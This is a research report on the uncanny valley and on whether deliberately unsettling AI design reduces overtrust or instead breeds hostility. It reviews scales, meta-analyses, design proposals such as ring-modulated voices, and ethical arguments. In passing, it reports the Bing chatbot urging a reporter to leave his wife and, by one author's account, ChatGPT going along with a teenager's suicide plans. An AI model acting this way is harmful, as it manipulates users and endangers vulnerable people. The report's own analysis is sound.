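# Does perceived eeriness in AI agents reduce overtrust or produce hostility and misuse?

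## What eeriness, overtrust and misuse mean here

Eeriness here means the cold unease people sometimes feel toward an artificial agent, such as a robot, an animated character or a talking chatbot, most often when it seems almost but not quite human. Designers have mostly treated it as a fault to remove. Some writers now propose leaving it in, or even producing it on purpose, because they think people who feel uneasy with a machine will check its answers and grow less attached to it. Others expect eeriness to provoke contempt, insults and the rejection of good advice.

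Suppose a woman with high blood pressure asks a talking chatbot whether she can take a cold remedy. In one version, it answers in a warm voice that is hard to tell from a person's. In the other, it says the same words, but the pauses are slightly misplaced and the vowels a little too long. If the answer is wrong, the second voice may help her by making her uneasy enough to call a pharmacist before taking anything. If the answer is a correct warning, the same unease may lead her to ignore it. She may also swear at the chatbot. How often each of these happens is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret unless feelings, trust and behavior have separate terms.

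### Mori's valley

The modern idea of eeriness comes from a short essay that Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, published in 1970 in *Energy*, a magazine of Esso's Japanese subsidiary. The authorised English translation, *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), describes a graph of people's affinity for an object against its likeness to a human being. An industrial robot sits near the origin because it has no face or legs and people feel little affinity for it. A toy robot with a head, arms and legs sits halfway up the first hill. Affinity then falls sharply into the valley. Near the bottom is a prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints, which seems real until someone shakes it and feels a cold, boneless grip. Past the valley, affinity rises to a second peak, a healthy living person.

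Movement makes the slopes steeper. Mori's example is a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that smiled using 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. The smile became creepy when it was slowed to half speed.

Mori called the feeling in the valley *bukimi*, which Robertson (2020), in *No Place for Robots*, breaks down as "bad" plus "feeling" and would translate as "eerie". The translation "uncanny" dates from a 1978 book by the critic Jasia Reichardt. It has led many writers to connect Mori with Freud's essay on the uncanny, although Mori never mentions Freud.

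The word on the vertical axis, *shinwakan*, is harder to translate. Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *My Robotic Doppelgänger*, could not find it in any dictionary. They split it into *shinwa* (being friendly with one another, or of similar mind) and *kan* (a sense of), and settled on "likeability". The first English translation used "familiarity", which *Circling Around the Uncanny Valley* (Lay, Brace and colleagues, 2016) notes can mean either closeness or a mere lack of novelty. The 2012 translation used "affinity". If the axis measures familiarity, which grows with exposure, the valley may be a phase people get over. But someone can know a robot well and still dislike it, so a valley in likeability may last.

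In an interview with Kageki (2012), in *An Uncanny Mind*, Mori called his curve "more of a piece of advice" to robot designers than a scientific statement, and traced it to his childhood dislike of wax figures. No robots that looked human existed when he wrote. Robertson notes that his axes have no fixed intervals. Some of his placements are also odd, such as a stuffed animal ranked as more human than a humanoid robot, as Lay and colleagues observe. Researchers have since tested the curve, and MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, cites a meta-analysis that found a large effect, though its cause is still disputed.

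Mori advised designers to stop at the first peak, where human likeness is moderate and affinity is high. His examples were eyeglasses, which look nothing like eyes but still suit a face, and a bare wooden hand made by a carver of Buddha statues. His recommendation amounts to unmistakably artificial design, meaning a presentation that nobody could confuse with a human and that is not meant to cause unease. Proposals for deliberate eeriness reverse this advice by calling for unsettling design, meaning a presentation chosen to make users feel some unease. A flat synthetic voice could fall into either category, depending on how listeners take it.

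### Measuring eeriness

Perceived eeriness is an observer's rating, not a property of the agent. For example, in *It almost wanted to hurt someone*, Turner, Vanderschantz and colleagues (2026) built a robot whose face, body and movements were supposed to be creepy. Participants rated it only moderately disturbing on average and disagreed widely, with descriptions from "angry and unfriendly" to "cool and cute".

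The questionnaire made for the uncanny valley comes from *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect* (Ho and MacDorman, 2017). Thirty people sorted twelve characters into categories and explained their choices. The characters included a Roomba vacuum cleaner, a few humanlike robots, several computer-animated people and two real ones. The explanations supplied new adjectives, and 1,311 students then rated video clips of the characters using both the old and new words. The final questionnaire kept 18 word pairs, nine for eeriness, four for attractiveness and five for humanness.

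Many robot studies instead use the likeability scale from the "Godspeed" questionnaires, which Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) assembled in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* so that engineers would stop inventing their own. Turner and colleagues used the "disturbance" scale from a newer instrument, which Spatola, Kühnlenz and Cheng published in 2021. The item lists below follow Ho and MacDorman and the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) and *Human Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale (HRIES)* (2025).

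| Scale | Task for the rater | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Eeriness index | Place the agent between two words, from −3 to +3 | nine pairs, including plain–weird, dull–freaky, bland–uncanny, boring–shocking and uninspiring–spine-tingling |
| Godspeed likeability | Place the agent between two words, from 1 to 5 | dislike–like, unfriendly–friendly, unkind–kind, unpleasant–pleasant, awful–nice |
| HRIES disturbance | Rate how closely each word fits the agent, from 1 to 7 | creepy, scary, uncanny, weird |

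These do not measure the same thing. The low end of the eeriness index consists of words like dull, plain and boring, so an agent can score higher by being exciting. Ho and MacDorman wanted the index to be distinct from humanness and attractiveness, and its correlations with them were .04 and −.06. They dropped the pair ordinary–creepy, although creepy is the most natural word for the feeling, in part because creepy ratings fell as attractiveness rose (a correlation of −.45). HRI Scale Database's *Uncanny Valley Effect* (2025), a review of the instrument, also criticizes its definition as ambiguous and says the scale's structure has not been checked with a new sample.

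The likeability scale has the opposite weakness. It contains nothing about eeriness, so a low score could equally mean that an agent is unsettling or merely rude. Ho and MacDorman also report correlations between .67 and .89 among the Godspeed ratings for anthropomorphism (human qualities attributed to the robot), animacy and likeability, and doubt that these are separate concepts. A study that finds lower likeability for a nearly human agent therefore doesn't show that anyone found it eerie.

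Eeriness also differs from horror. Ho and MacDorman describe the uncanny feeling as "associated with, but not equivalent to, fear, anxiety, and disgust". A worker beside a fast industrial arm may fear being hit without finding the machine strange. The woman listening to the odd voice is unsettled even though she faces no threat she could name. The disturbance scale doesn't clearly separate the two feelings, since it counts "scary" and "uncanny" toward the same total.

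"Creepy technology" is a broader term still. Researchers in human-computer interaction use it for things with no face or voice, such as a device that seems to have too much information about its owner. Woźniak and colleagues (2021), in *Creepy Technology*, looked for reports of creepiness outside robotics, held ten focus groups and built a scale from the results. *Exploring Creepy Futures* (Ramirez Gomez and Stawarz, 2025) summarizes the resulting definition, under which a technology is creepy when its data collection or humanlike features clash with social norms and expectations. The topic has since grown enough for a systematic literature review at CHI, *The Nuances of Creepiness* (Jarsve, Sienkiewicz and colleagues, 2026). Eeriness about an agent is only one part of creepiness in this sense. Someone may switch off a microphone because of where the recordings go, a sensible privacy worry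 that would remain even if the assistant sounded charming.

### Trust, reliance and attachment

"She trusts the chatbot" can mean that she thinks it competent, that she feels comfortable depending on it, or that she does what it recommends. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) separate these meanings in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. A person forms an impression of how trustworthy a system is, and that impression influences their trust, an attitude of willingness to rely on the system where something could go wrong. Trust may or may not lead to action. The person's impression, trust and actions need not match how good the system really is.

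People's stated trust in an AI system does not always match how they use it, which is a particular problem for research on eeriness. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust an AI system and then do not use it. They also report a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but shifted their judgements about as much after advice from either. The woman with the cold remedy could likewise give the odd voice a poor trust rating and take the tablets anyway. Trust ratings alone therefore cannot show whether eeriness protects people from bad advice.

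Overtrust is more confidence in a system than its performance warrants. Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, notes that people are not very good at judging how much to trust machines. Overtrust leads to overreliance, which means acting on a system's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, also count handing over decisions that people ought to keep as overreliance. Their examples include lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up.

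To measure reliance, researchers usually let people answer a question, show them the AI's advice and let them answer again. The final answer alone would not do, because a person may have agreed with the AI from the start. For yes-or-no questions they count how often people switch to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates they use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

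Someone who first guesses 100, is advised that the answer is 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

These numbers don't measure whether people were right to rely on the AI. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and a design can improve one while worsening the other. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Users of a pleasant version accept 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong, and users of an eerie version accept 70%. The eerie version reduces overreliance, since its users accept 14 wrong answers instead of 18, but they also accept 56 right answers instead of 72. Unless they do better than the AI on the questions where they overrule it, they end up worse off. For eeriness to work as a safeguard,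 it would have to make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just warier of all answers.

Trusting AI too little and trusting it too much can both cause harm. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) reported a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Doctors too uneasy to use such a tool would lose that gain. NPR (November 2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, described a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of one month's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. A voter who believed every answer could miss a deadline.

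Attachment is an emotional bond with an agent that makes losing it or being away from it distressing. Ibrahim and colleagues treat unhealthy attachment as an emotional form of overreliance, in which people lean on a chatbot for support or companionship and may let human relationships lapse. They suspect that attachment also makes people more willing to accept a chatbot's factual claims, but leave the question to future research. People can be attached to a chatbot without relying on it for information, as when a man badly misses his companion chatbot during an outage but never asks it about money.

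### Two meanings of misuse

In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, "misuse" means relying on a machine too much and "disuse" means neglecting one without good reason. Ibrahim and colleagues and Rodriguez both adopt these terms from Parasuraman and Riley's typology of automation use. Misuse in this sense does not require ill will and is usually unintentional. Ibrahim and colleagues list people's existing discomfort with automation among the causes of disuse, and an unsettling design would be meant to create a similar discomfort.

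The worry that eeriness might produce "hostility and misuse" uses "misuse" in its everyday sense, which includes acts such as kicking a robot. In the technical sense, misuse is the behaviour that overtrust leads to, so asking whether eeriness reduces overtrust or produces misuse would make little sense. From here on, this report uses "overreliance", as defined above, for the technical sense, and "abuse" for insults, sexual harassment, physical attack and deliberate mistreatment directed at an agent.

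## Three positions on unsettling AI design

Most people who write about this subject worry that chatbots now sound so human that people trust them and grow fond of them largely regardless of how well they work. They disagree about the remedy. Pete Foley, a consultant who applies behavioural science to product design, would make chatbots slightly unsettling. Several security researchers, consumer advocates and technology executives want AI that nobody could mistake for a person, but see no need to disturb anyone. Roboticists in Mori's tradition regard unease as a defect, whatever its purpose.

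### Adding a little unease

Foley, in *Have We Made AI Interfaces Too Human?*, a guest post on an innovation blog, writes that he used to treat the uncanny valley as a fault to fix. Now he worries about machines so humanlike that they no longer seem eerie. He gives the example of Adam Raine, who took his own life after ChatGPT, by Foley's account, went along with his plans. Foley thinks no sane person would have gone along with them, and that the humanlike interface gave Raine an illusion of compassion. He asks whether making AI slightly creepy might help prevent another such death.

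Put in order, with support from other writers where Foley is brief, the argument runs like this:

1. People can feel that something is artificial before they can say why. A synthetic voice with slightly wrong intonation used to sound odd even to listeners who couldn't have pointed to the error. Early drum machines kept such perfect time that they felt unreal, until engineers added random variations too small for anyone to notice.
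2. That feeling no longer warns people about AI. Foley thinks AI has "marched through" the valley, so its output feels human although, in his view, it has no human ethics or empathy behind it.
3. Fluent prose removes effort that used to make people think. Someone who searches the web the old way has to open pages, compare them and assemble an answer, which takes some understanding. A chatbot supplies finished paragraphs that she can paste into a report unread. She is least likely to stop and think when the answer agrees with what she already believed.
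4. Written warnings do not make up for this. OpenAI puts a notice under its chat window that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Reinecke, in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, doubts that this is enough. She argues that people see minds too readily because taking the wind for a predator cost our ancestors little, while the opposite mistake could kill them. They also treat language as a strong sign that somebody is there. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?*, describe the impression of humanness as largely involuntary too.
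5. A feeling of unease is also involuntary, so it can compete where a notice can't. A user who feels a slight chill doubts the speaker without having to remember a warning, and the doubt may make her reread the answer or look it up.

Mori lends some support to the idea that eeriness is useful, since he called it an integral part of our instinct for self-preservation. In a footnote he suggested that it guards people against dangers close at hand, such as corpses and members of other species, rather than against windstorms and floods. But a wrong answer about a cold remedy isn't a danger of that kind. If Mori is right, the instinct makes people back away from a body, whereas Foley needs it to make them examine a claim. He gives no evidence that backing away leads to examining.

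Foley proposes only a little uncanniness. He compares it to vaccination and to letting children run some risks, where a little of something harmful does good. He anticipates the objection that a user who questions every answer might as well not use AI, and replies that checking should depend on the stakes and that people should treat important output as a hypothesis. He says a little uncanniness "would not begin to deal with" all the problems, including the one he fears more, that people will treat AI as an oracle and let their own judgement decay, as he thinks calculators weakened arithmetic.

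The reply about stakes exposes a difficulty with Foley's idea, because an eerie voice would accompany every answer, important or trivial, right or wrong. The woman with high blood pressure would feel the same unease asking about tomorrow's weather as asking about her tablets. Gas companies add a foul smell to odourless natural gas for much the same reason that Foley wants unease, because people react to a stink sooner than to a notice, but people smell it only when gas escapes. A designer could try to make the voice stranger when the system was less sure of its answer, but that would work only if the system's confidence was lower when it was wrong. Foley does not propose this or name a particular voice, face or style of writing, so his idea is not yet specific enough to test.

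### Making AI unmistakably artificial

In *An Uncanny Moat* (15 November 2024), the blogger BorisTheBrave argues that AI companies should make machines that are "impossible to confuse with a real person". Unlike Foley, he does not ask for them to be creepy. He wants companies to follow the example of animation studios. The makers of films such as *The Polar Express* aimed for realistic people and fell short, and although studios can now render convincing humans, they still mostly give their animated characters exaggerated features. A chatbot might talk like a fusty butler, as C-3PO does in *Star Wars*, or speak with an autotuned burr. He thought ChatGPT's hedging corporate prose already served the purpose, probably by accident.

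The fuller case for unmistakably artificial design draws on several writers:

1. People need to know whether they are dealing with a person. A human voice on the telephone may belong to a friend, while an artificial one serves whoever controls it.
2. Telling people once does not settle the matter, because they respond socially to machines that they know to be machines.
3. Much of the human likeness that provokes this response is optional, and companies add it because it pays.
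4. Designers should therefore leave it out, and put a constant, perceptible sign of artificiality into the voice or manner itself.
5. The sign has only to be recognizable. Making it unpleasant would add a cost without making the machine any easier to identify.

BorisTheBrave gives two reasons for caring about the line between humans and machines. The first is that AI characters may change how people treat one another. He expects companies to create "junk personalities", much as food companies engineer snacks that taste better than natural food but lack its nourishment. These characters would fawn on users and have none of the flaws that make real people difficult, so someone who talks mostly to them may lose the patience that other people require. The second reason is political. The more people personify AI, the more kindly they will judge it when deciding whether it is sentient and how to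 regulate it. He suspects this happened to Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who concluded that the company's chatbot was sentient after it gave sensible replies to his questions about sentience.

Consumer advocates reached the same remedy by way of fraud and manipulation. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023) is a long attack on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "counterfeit people". The group lists the features that encourage users to see a person:

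- first-person pronouns, opinions and phrases such as "I think"
- "um", "uh" and thoughtful pauses
- lifelike voices, faces and bodies
- emojis and other expressions of emotion
- personal anecdotes, which imply a life outside the chat window

Public Citizen argues that companies can remove all of these humanlike features, just as they already pay contractors to reduce toxic output. The group objects to features that are of little use and create a lot of false intimacy, but not to the voice of a satellite navigation device, which lets drivers keep their eyes on the road and deceives nobody about what the device can do. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong call the abuse of people's tendency to treat machines as human "dishonest anthropomorphism", and stress that it works even on people who know they are talking to a machine. Public Citizen cites an experiment from 2000 in which people evaluated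 a computer more politely when they typed the evaluation on that same computer, then firmly denied believing that computers have feelings.

The group therefore demands that companies restrict the features themselves as well as repeat their disclosures. Its ten proposed policies include a ban on counterfeit humans in sales, limits on emojis, first-person pronouns and humanlike avatars, and a ban on marketing humanlike AI to anyone under 18. The historian Harari (2024), in *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, goes further and wants a ban on AI that pretends to be human, which he considers a danger to democracy. The University of Sydney's *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* proposes milder measures, starting with making people aware of how persuasive chatbots are and then making disclosure compulsory. It warns that a trusted AI companion could casually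 recommend a product.

Human likeness may be harder to remove than Public Citizen implies. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish features that designers choose, such as a name or a typing icon, from those that arise because language models learn from text that people wrote about their own lives. A company can delete an icon quickly, but removing the learned features takes further training, and natural language is itself a humanlike cue.

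#### The ring modulator

*AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, by Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Barath Raghavan, makes the most specific proposal of this kind, which is to put AI voices through a ring modulator, an old audio effect. Schneier and Raghavan want a sign that works in any language or culture, even in a one-second clip, without limiting what the system can say. A spoken label fails that test because a listener who joins late will miss it.

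A ring modulator multiplies one sound wave by another, in this case the voice by a steady low tone. Multiplying two tones produces two new ones, at the sum and the difference of their frequencies. A 200 Hz component of a voice and a 30 Hz modulator thus give 170 Hz and 230 Hz. An engineer who wants only part of the effect can mix the product with the original:

output = (1 − d) × voice + d × voice × sin(2πft)

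Here f is the modulator's frequency, t is time and d is the depth of the effect. Voiced speech consists of tones at multiples of the speaker's pitch, such as 200, 400 and 600 Hz. With f at 30 Hz and d at 0.2, the 200 Hz tone keeps 80% of its strength and gains a new tone on each side at 10% of the original strength. The added tones fall between the original ones, and listeners hear a metallic buzz over words that remain clear.

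Schneier and Raghavan suggest a frequency between 30 and 80 Hz and an amplitude of at least 20%, and expect the industry to test and adjust both. Their samples, made with a 50-line script that Anthropic's Claude wrote, use 30 Hz at amplitudes of 25% and 40%. They chose the effect partly because listeners have associated it with robots since the 1960s, when the makers of *Doctor Who* ran actors' voices through a ring modulator at about 30 Hz to create the Daleks.

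Schneier and Raghavan concede that scammers will ignore the rule. They count on the big companies that supply most artificial voices to follow it, much as BorisTheBrave thinks a handful of popular products would set the public's idea of how AI sounds. They don't address the risk that once people have learned that machines buzz, a cloned voice without the buzz may convince them more easily. They do expect everyone to learn that a relative who phones for money may be a fake, but for their scheme to work, people would need to learn this at least as well as they learn to associate the buzz with machines.

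The buzz might also unsettle some people. A listener who grew up with the murderous Daleks might hear menace where another hears only a machine, and a sound meant to identify the machine would then work as unsettling design. Recognizing a machine does not guarantee caution either, since in some experiments people have followed robotic agents more readily than humanlike ones.

#### Interrupting the illusion

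Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, comes closest to uniting the two camps. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he warns of "seemingly conscious AI", a system that would show every outward sign of consciousness whether or not it was conscious. He thinks engineers could build one from existing parts: fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory, claims to have experiences, and some freedom to set its own goals. In a shorter newspaper article, *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (2025), he says he fears people will demand rights and even citizenship for such systems. He regards whether they really are conscious as a distraction, since the illusion is enough to cause the harm.

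He proposes AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI". A disclaimer such as "As an AI model I don't have consciousness" would not be enough for him. He also wants engineers to build in "moments of disruption" that break the illusion and gently remind users what they are talking to, perhaps as a legal requirement.

Suleyman's position differs from Foley's because he wants the interruptions to work "gently", but users might not experience them that way. Mori's prosthetic hand becomes eerie when someone who thought it was real feels how cold it is. A chatbot that is warm for an hour and then stops acting human could have the same effect. The interruptions would be safest in a system that had never seemed very human, which is the kind Suleyman wants Microsoft to build.

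### Keeping eeriness out

Mori recommended an unmistakably artificial design as well, but for a different reason. He hoped people would like it. The tradition that follows him can be set out as an argument against eeriness of any strength:

1. Machines help only people who are willing to deal with them. Mori wanted a map of the valley so that designers could make devices "to which people can relate comfortably".
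2. Designers cannot measure out eeriness in careful doses. In his interview with Kageki, Mori compared a nearly human robot to a carving of the Buddha, which one last touch of the knife may ruin.
3. Unease about an agent spreads to whatever it offers, so people will turn down sound advice along with bad.
4. People treat what disgusts them worse, and may carry the habit over to humans and animals.
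5. Designers can give people a clearly artificial agent that they enjoy using, so none of these costs is necessary.

MacDorman traces the tradition to Chikamatsu Monzaemon (1653–1724), who wrote for the puppet theatre and kabuki. Chikamatsu distinguished four degrees of realism: the unreal, conceptual realism, surface realism and the real. He thought that surface realism, which copies outward appearance, lacked soul, and that conceptual realism moved audiences. In conceptual realism, the emotion comes from what events mean to the characters, so the puppet need not look alive. MacDorman finds the same lesson in Mori, and concludes that both men show how to design robots that "do not unsettle but delight".

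Designers today often follow Mori's warning, and Stein and MacDorman (2024) describe this caution as the usual approach in robotics. They add that appearance is no longer the only hazard. People may also recoil from machines that seem to think or feel too much like humans. Researchers call this reaction the uncanny valley of mind, and a chatbot with no face can cause it. Public Citizen recalls that the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose felt "deeply unsettled, even frightened" in 2023 after Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kishnani (2025) extends Mori's advice to chatbots, calling work on the uncanny valley in both text and images essential to users' trust and comfort.

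Commercial writers reach the same conclusion. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Godin (2026) advises companies that use AI for customer service or therapy not to fake humanness, so that customers don't get "the ick" when they find out it's AI. He says that triggering this ancient survival mechanism is rarely good for anyone's career.

The worry about rejected advice is the most practical of these arguments. Akbulut and colleagues warn that extreme aversion to humanlike robots calls their practical value into question. They also note that hospital patients may feel shame before a humanlike robot and withhold information it needs. Shame is different from eeriness, but it shows how patients can get worse care because of how a machine makes them feel. Foley would have to reply that uneasy users check elsewhere, but the woman with the cold remedy may find the pharmacy closed or may not be inclined to call.

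Mori's own alternative has a drawback that his followers seldom mention, which is that people can easily love an agent that is obviously artificial. His graph places the toy robot safely before the uncanny valley, and he observed that children "seem to feel deeply attached" to such toys. C-3PO is one of the best-liked machines in cinema. A charming robot keeps people from confusing AI with humans, but it may make them more attached to it. Foley's position has the advantage if the aim is to prevent attachment, since he alone proposes making the machine less pleasant company.

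Asked about virtual worlds, Mori told The Japan Times (2022) that creepiness is no problem as long as people understand that the space is imaginary. He thought the problem began when they could no longer tell. His view that this confusion is worse than eeriness fits the positions of BorisTheBrave and Schneier better than that of designers who try to avoid the uncanny valley by using a flawless human voice to conceal that the speaker is a machine.

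### Whether it is right to unsettle people

Even if a little eeriness made people more careful, it might still be wrong to induce it. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose, as a general rule, that an AI's design should lead users to have emotional reactions that fit its actual capacities and moral status. Something has moral status, in their sense, if it matters for its own sake, as a cat does and a car does not.

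Users can go wrong by feeling too much or too little for an AI. Schwitzgebel and Sebo call the first mistake overshooting and imagine a parent who spends money on luxury features for a chatbot companion while their children need emergency dental care. Their example of the second, undershooting, is an AI with the full inner life of an adult human that its makers have put in a plain box with a text display. It longs to live, but when someone is about to delete it, it can only display a notice that deletion will cancel ongoing tasks, with a choice of yes or no. Users can also have the wrong kind of feeling, for example because they mistake an AI's misery for contentment.

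Because the rule concerns feelings rather than beliefs, Schwitzgebel and Sebo are close to Foley on the weakness of labels. They describe a machine with an expressive face and a notice that reads "I am not sentient". Its user may believe the notice and still feel that somebody is there, so Schwitzgebel and Sebo would change the face.

They would not, however, replace it with a frightening one. For systems that probably have no interests of their own, they advise against designs that evoke strong emotional reactions, including revulsion and love, outside fiction and role-play. For systems that may have such interests, they reject "repellent monsters" along with bland boxes and idealized servants. In the short term, they want a "sense of non-repulsive alterity", a feeling that the thing is different without being disgusting. They suggest combining a face and voice with shifting, amorphous features.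 They admit that this mixture might fall into the uncanny valley and repel people, in which case they would try something else.

Foley could still claim some support from Schwitzgebel and Sebo, who think designers may compensate when users predictably overreact, for instance by playing down humanlike features. The designer is then still trying to produce a fitting feeling. Schwitzgebel and Sebo distinguish this from inducing an unfitting feeling because it is useful, which they say arguably amounts to deception. They take no side on whether that could ever be justified in ordinary circumstances.

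Much depends on whether unease is an appropriate response to an AI agent. Supporters argue that a caring voice implies someone who cares, so if nobody does, the sense that something is off is accurate. Critics reply that the unease is accurate only about the speaker. Users cannot judge from it whether the answer is correct, and they have to act on the answer.

That objection is stronger when the aim is to prevent overreliance than when it is to prevent attachment, because attachment is a feeling about the speaker.

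*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, raises the more basic objection that the rule assumes someone can judge an AI's moral standing with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo answer that a design should convey the uncertainty, for example by giving more expressive features to systems that are more likely to matter morally. Schwitzgebel has also proposed that developers avoid building systems whose moral standing is radically unclear. Neither proposal leaves much room for making an AI repulsive when its moral standing is in doubt.

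#### Cruelty

The fear that disgust makes cruelty seem acceptable rests partly on how people treat animals. Schwitzgebel and Sebo point out that people credit crabs and shrimps with less capacity for suffering than cats and dogs, and that such perceptions help to sustain harm on an enormous scale. If an AI ever had interests, an eerie design could lead people to discount them in the same way. If no AI ever has interests, the concern is how mistreating AI affects people. Kate Darling, who writes about robots, draws on Kant's view of animals to suggest that habitual callousness toward lifelike machines might spread to living things.

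Her suggestion also counts against lovable chatbots, which could harden people who learn to ignore them. Schwitzgebel and Sebo use it to argue against machines that seem more sentient than they are, because users must keep suppressing their sympathy. Researchers have recorded people insulting and attacking many kinds of agents, so the case against Foley needs evidence that eeriness increases the abuse.

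#### Manipulation

Critics of humanlike design object that it bypasses people's judgement. *The Precautionary Approach to AI* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that likability engineers feelings of trust, which people then treat as facts. Engineered distrust seems open to the same objection. A company that makes a voice creepy so that users will doubt it is relying on a reflex, just as it would be if it made the voice sweet.

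Two differences favour Foley. Sweetness usually benefits the seller, while doubt leads users to rely on their own judgement or on other people. And if the unease really is involuntary, a company could announce it without spoiling the effect. Openness matters most, because Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that a state might allow emotionally misleading AI for adults if it is clearly labelled. They accept that adults may take risks with their own feelings, as they may with cigars, but would consider banning the sale of such AI to children. By the same reasoning, adults should be able to turn off an unsettling voice.

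Many users would probably turn off an unsettling design if they could, and those most attached to a chatbot would have the strongest reason to. Letting them do so would remove much of the protection against overtrust. A company that refused would have to defend unsettling people against their will, and it would lose customers to friendlier rivals unless the law held all companies to the same rule.

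### The questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values and would survive any experiment. Most of it turns on five questions that experiments can address.

1. Can designers produce eeriness dependably? Foley needs a mild dose that works on most users. The robot that Turner and colleagues built to be creepy, which some participants found cute, suggests that this may be difficult. If reactions vary widely, one voice will frighten some people and amuse others.
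2. Does the feeling last? A reader who commented on *An Uncanny Moat* argued that people get used to strange characters and even grow fond of them. If so, Foley's safeguard would expire, perhaps within weeks, although the harms that his critics fear might fade as well. Schneier and Raghavan's buzz does not face this problem, since people should get better at recognizing it with practice.
3. Does eeriness reduce reliance on bad advice more than on good? A fall in both by the same amount would support the critics who expect people to reject sound warnings, and Foley has argued only that users would become more doubtful.
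4. Does it weaken attachment? Schwitzgebel and Sebo observe that some people fall in love with today's clunky AI companions while others find them revolting. An eerie design might drive away only those who were never likely to become attached.
5. Does it provoke abuse? An eerie agent might attract more insults and violence than a plain mechanical one, or people might simply avoid it. Avoidance would cost them the agent's good advice, but it would give them less occasion to practise cruelty.

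## How well the uncanny valley replicates

Designers can usually make people uneasy with a still picture that earlier viewers found eerie. Making a new picture by rule, such as by blending a robot's face into a human one, is much less reliable. Neither method is enough for Foley, who wants a conversational product to make most of its users mildly uneasy. Little of the evidence concerns such products.

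### Two meta-analyses

In *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022) pooled experiments designed to test the uncanny valley. Their March 2021 search found 468 studies (488 according to their methods section), of which 72 met their criteria and gave enough detail to calculate an effect size. After excluding two extreme results, they had 247 effect sizes, with an average of g = 1.01.

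Hedges' g is the gap between two average ratings, measured against how much individual ratings vary. Where the same people rate every figure, as in most of these experiments, the calculation starts from:

d = (average rating of A − average rating of B) ÷ (mean of the two standard deviations)

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction because small studies tend to exaggerate the effect. Suppose people rate creepiness from 1 to 7 and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. If a plain robot averages 3.0 and a nearly human android averages 4.5, g is about 1. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a large effect, the ratings overlap a good deal. If they follow bell curves of equal width, one person's rating of the android will exceed another person's rating of the robot only about three times in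 four.

Diel and colleagues sorted the experiments by how the researchers had produced their figures. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Technique | What the researchers do | Pooled g |
|---|---|---|
| Face distortion | Change features or proportions until a face no longer looks real | 1.46 (0.69 to 2.24) |
| Distinct entities | Choose pictures or videos of existing robots, characters and people | 1.20 (1.02 to 1.38) |
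| Realism render | Show figures at different levels of realism, for example as cartoons | 0.99 (0.62 to 1.36) |
| Morphing | Blend one image into another in steps | 0.94 (0.64 to 1.24) |
| Voice distortion | Alter recordings of human voices | Smaller than morphing |
| Motion manipulation | Distort an animated figure's movements | Smaller than morphing |
| Mismatch | Give a face features from a more or less humanlike one | Not significant |
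| Visuo-auditory mismatch | Give an animated figure the wrong kind of voice | Not significant |
| Emotion manipulation | Distort a facial expression | Not significant |
| Real-life encounter | Let people meet robots, androids and humans | Not significant (one paper) |

Face distortion ranks first, but based on only four papers. Choosing existing figures supplied the most data, 114 of the original 249 effects, but those pictures often differed in lighting, pose and expression as well as in humanlikeness. Three studies standardized their pictures, and their pooled effect was 0.82, with an interval from −0.12 to 1.77, which includes zero.

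The overall effect size of 1.01 is probably too high. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and when Diel and colleagues dropped the 66 least precise results, the average fell to 0.68. They also had to leave out 26 otherwise eligible studies that gave too little detail, mostly about non-significant results. Even so, the p-values across the experiments followed the pattern a real effect would produce, and Diel and colleagues found no sign that selective publication had created the effect.

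The average also combines two comparisons. When researchers compared a nearly human figure with an actual human, g was 1.34, and when they compared it with a plainly artificial figure, g was 0.64. The second number is the relevant one for designers, because a company that decides against an unsettling design would normally choose something unmistakably artificial instead. Diel and colleagues suspect that the first number partly reflects a general preference for people, whom raters tend to find warmer and more likeable than machines, whether or not the machines are eerie.

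The individual effects also vary widely, and chance differences between samples account for only about 1% of the variation. After allowing for technique, Diel and colleagues estimated the variance of the underlying effects at 0.91, a standard deviation of about 0.95. If the effects follow a bell curve around their average of 1.01, roughly one comparison in seven would show no valley or the opposite of one. Some of this spread comes from the questionnaires, since the researchers used 39 different measures of feeling, but a designer still cannot assume that a new figure will have an effect near the average.

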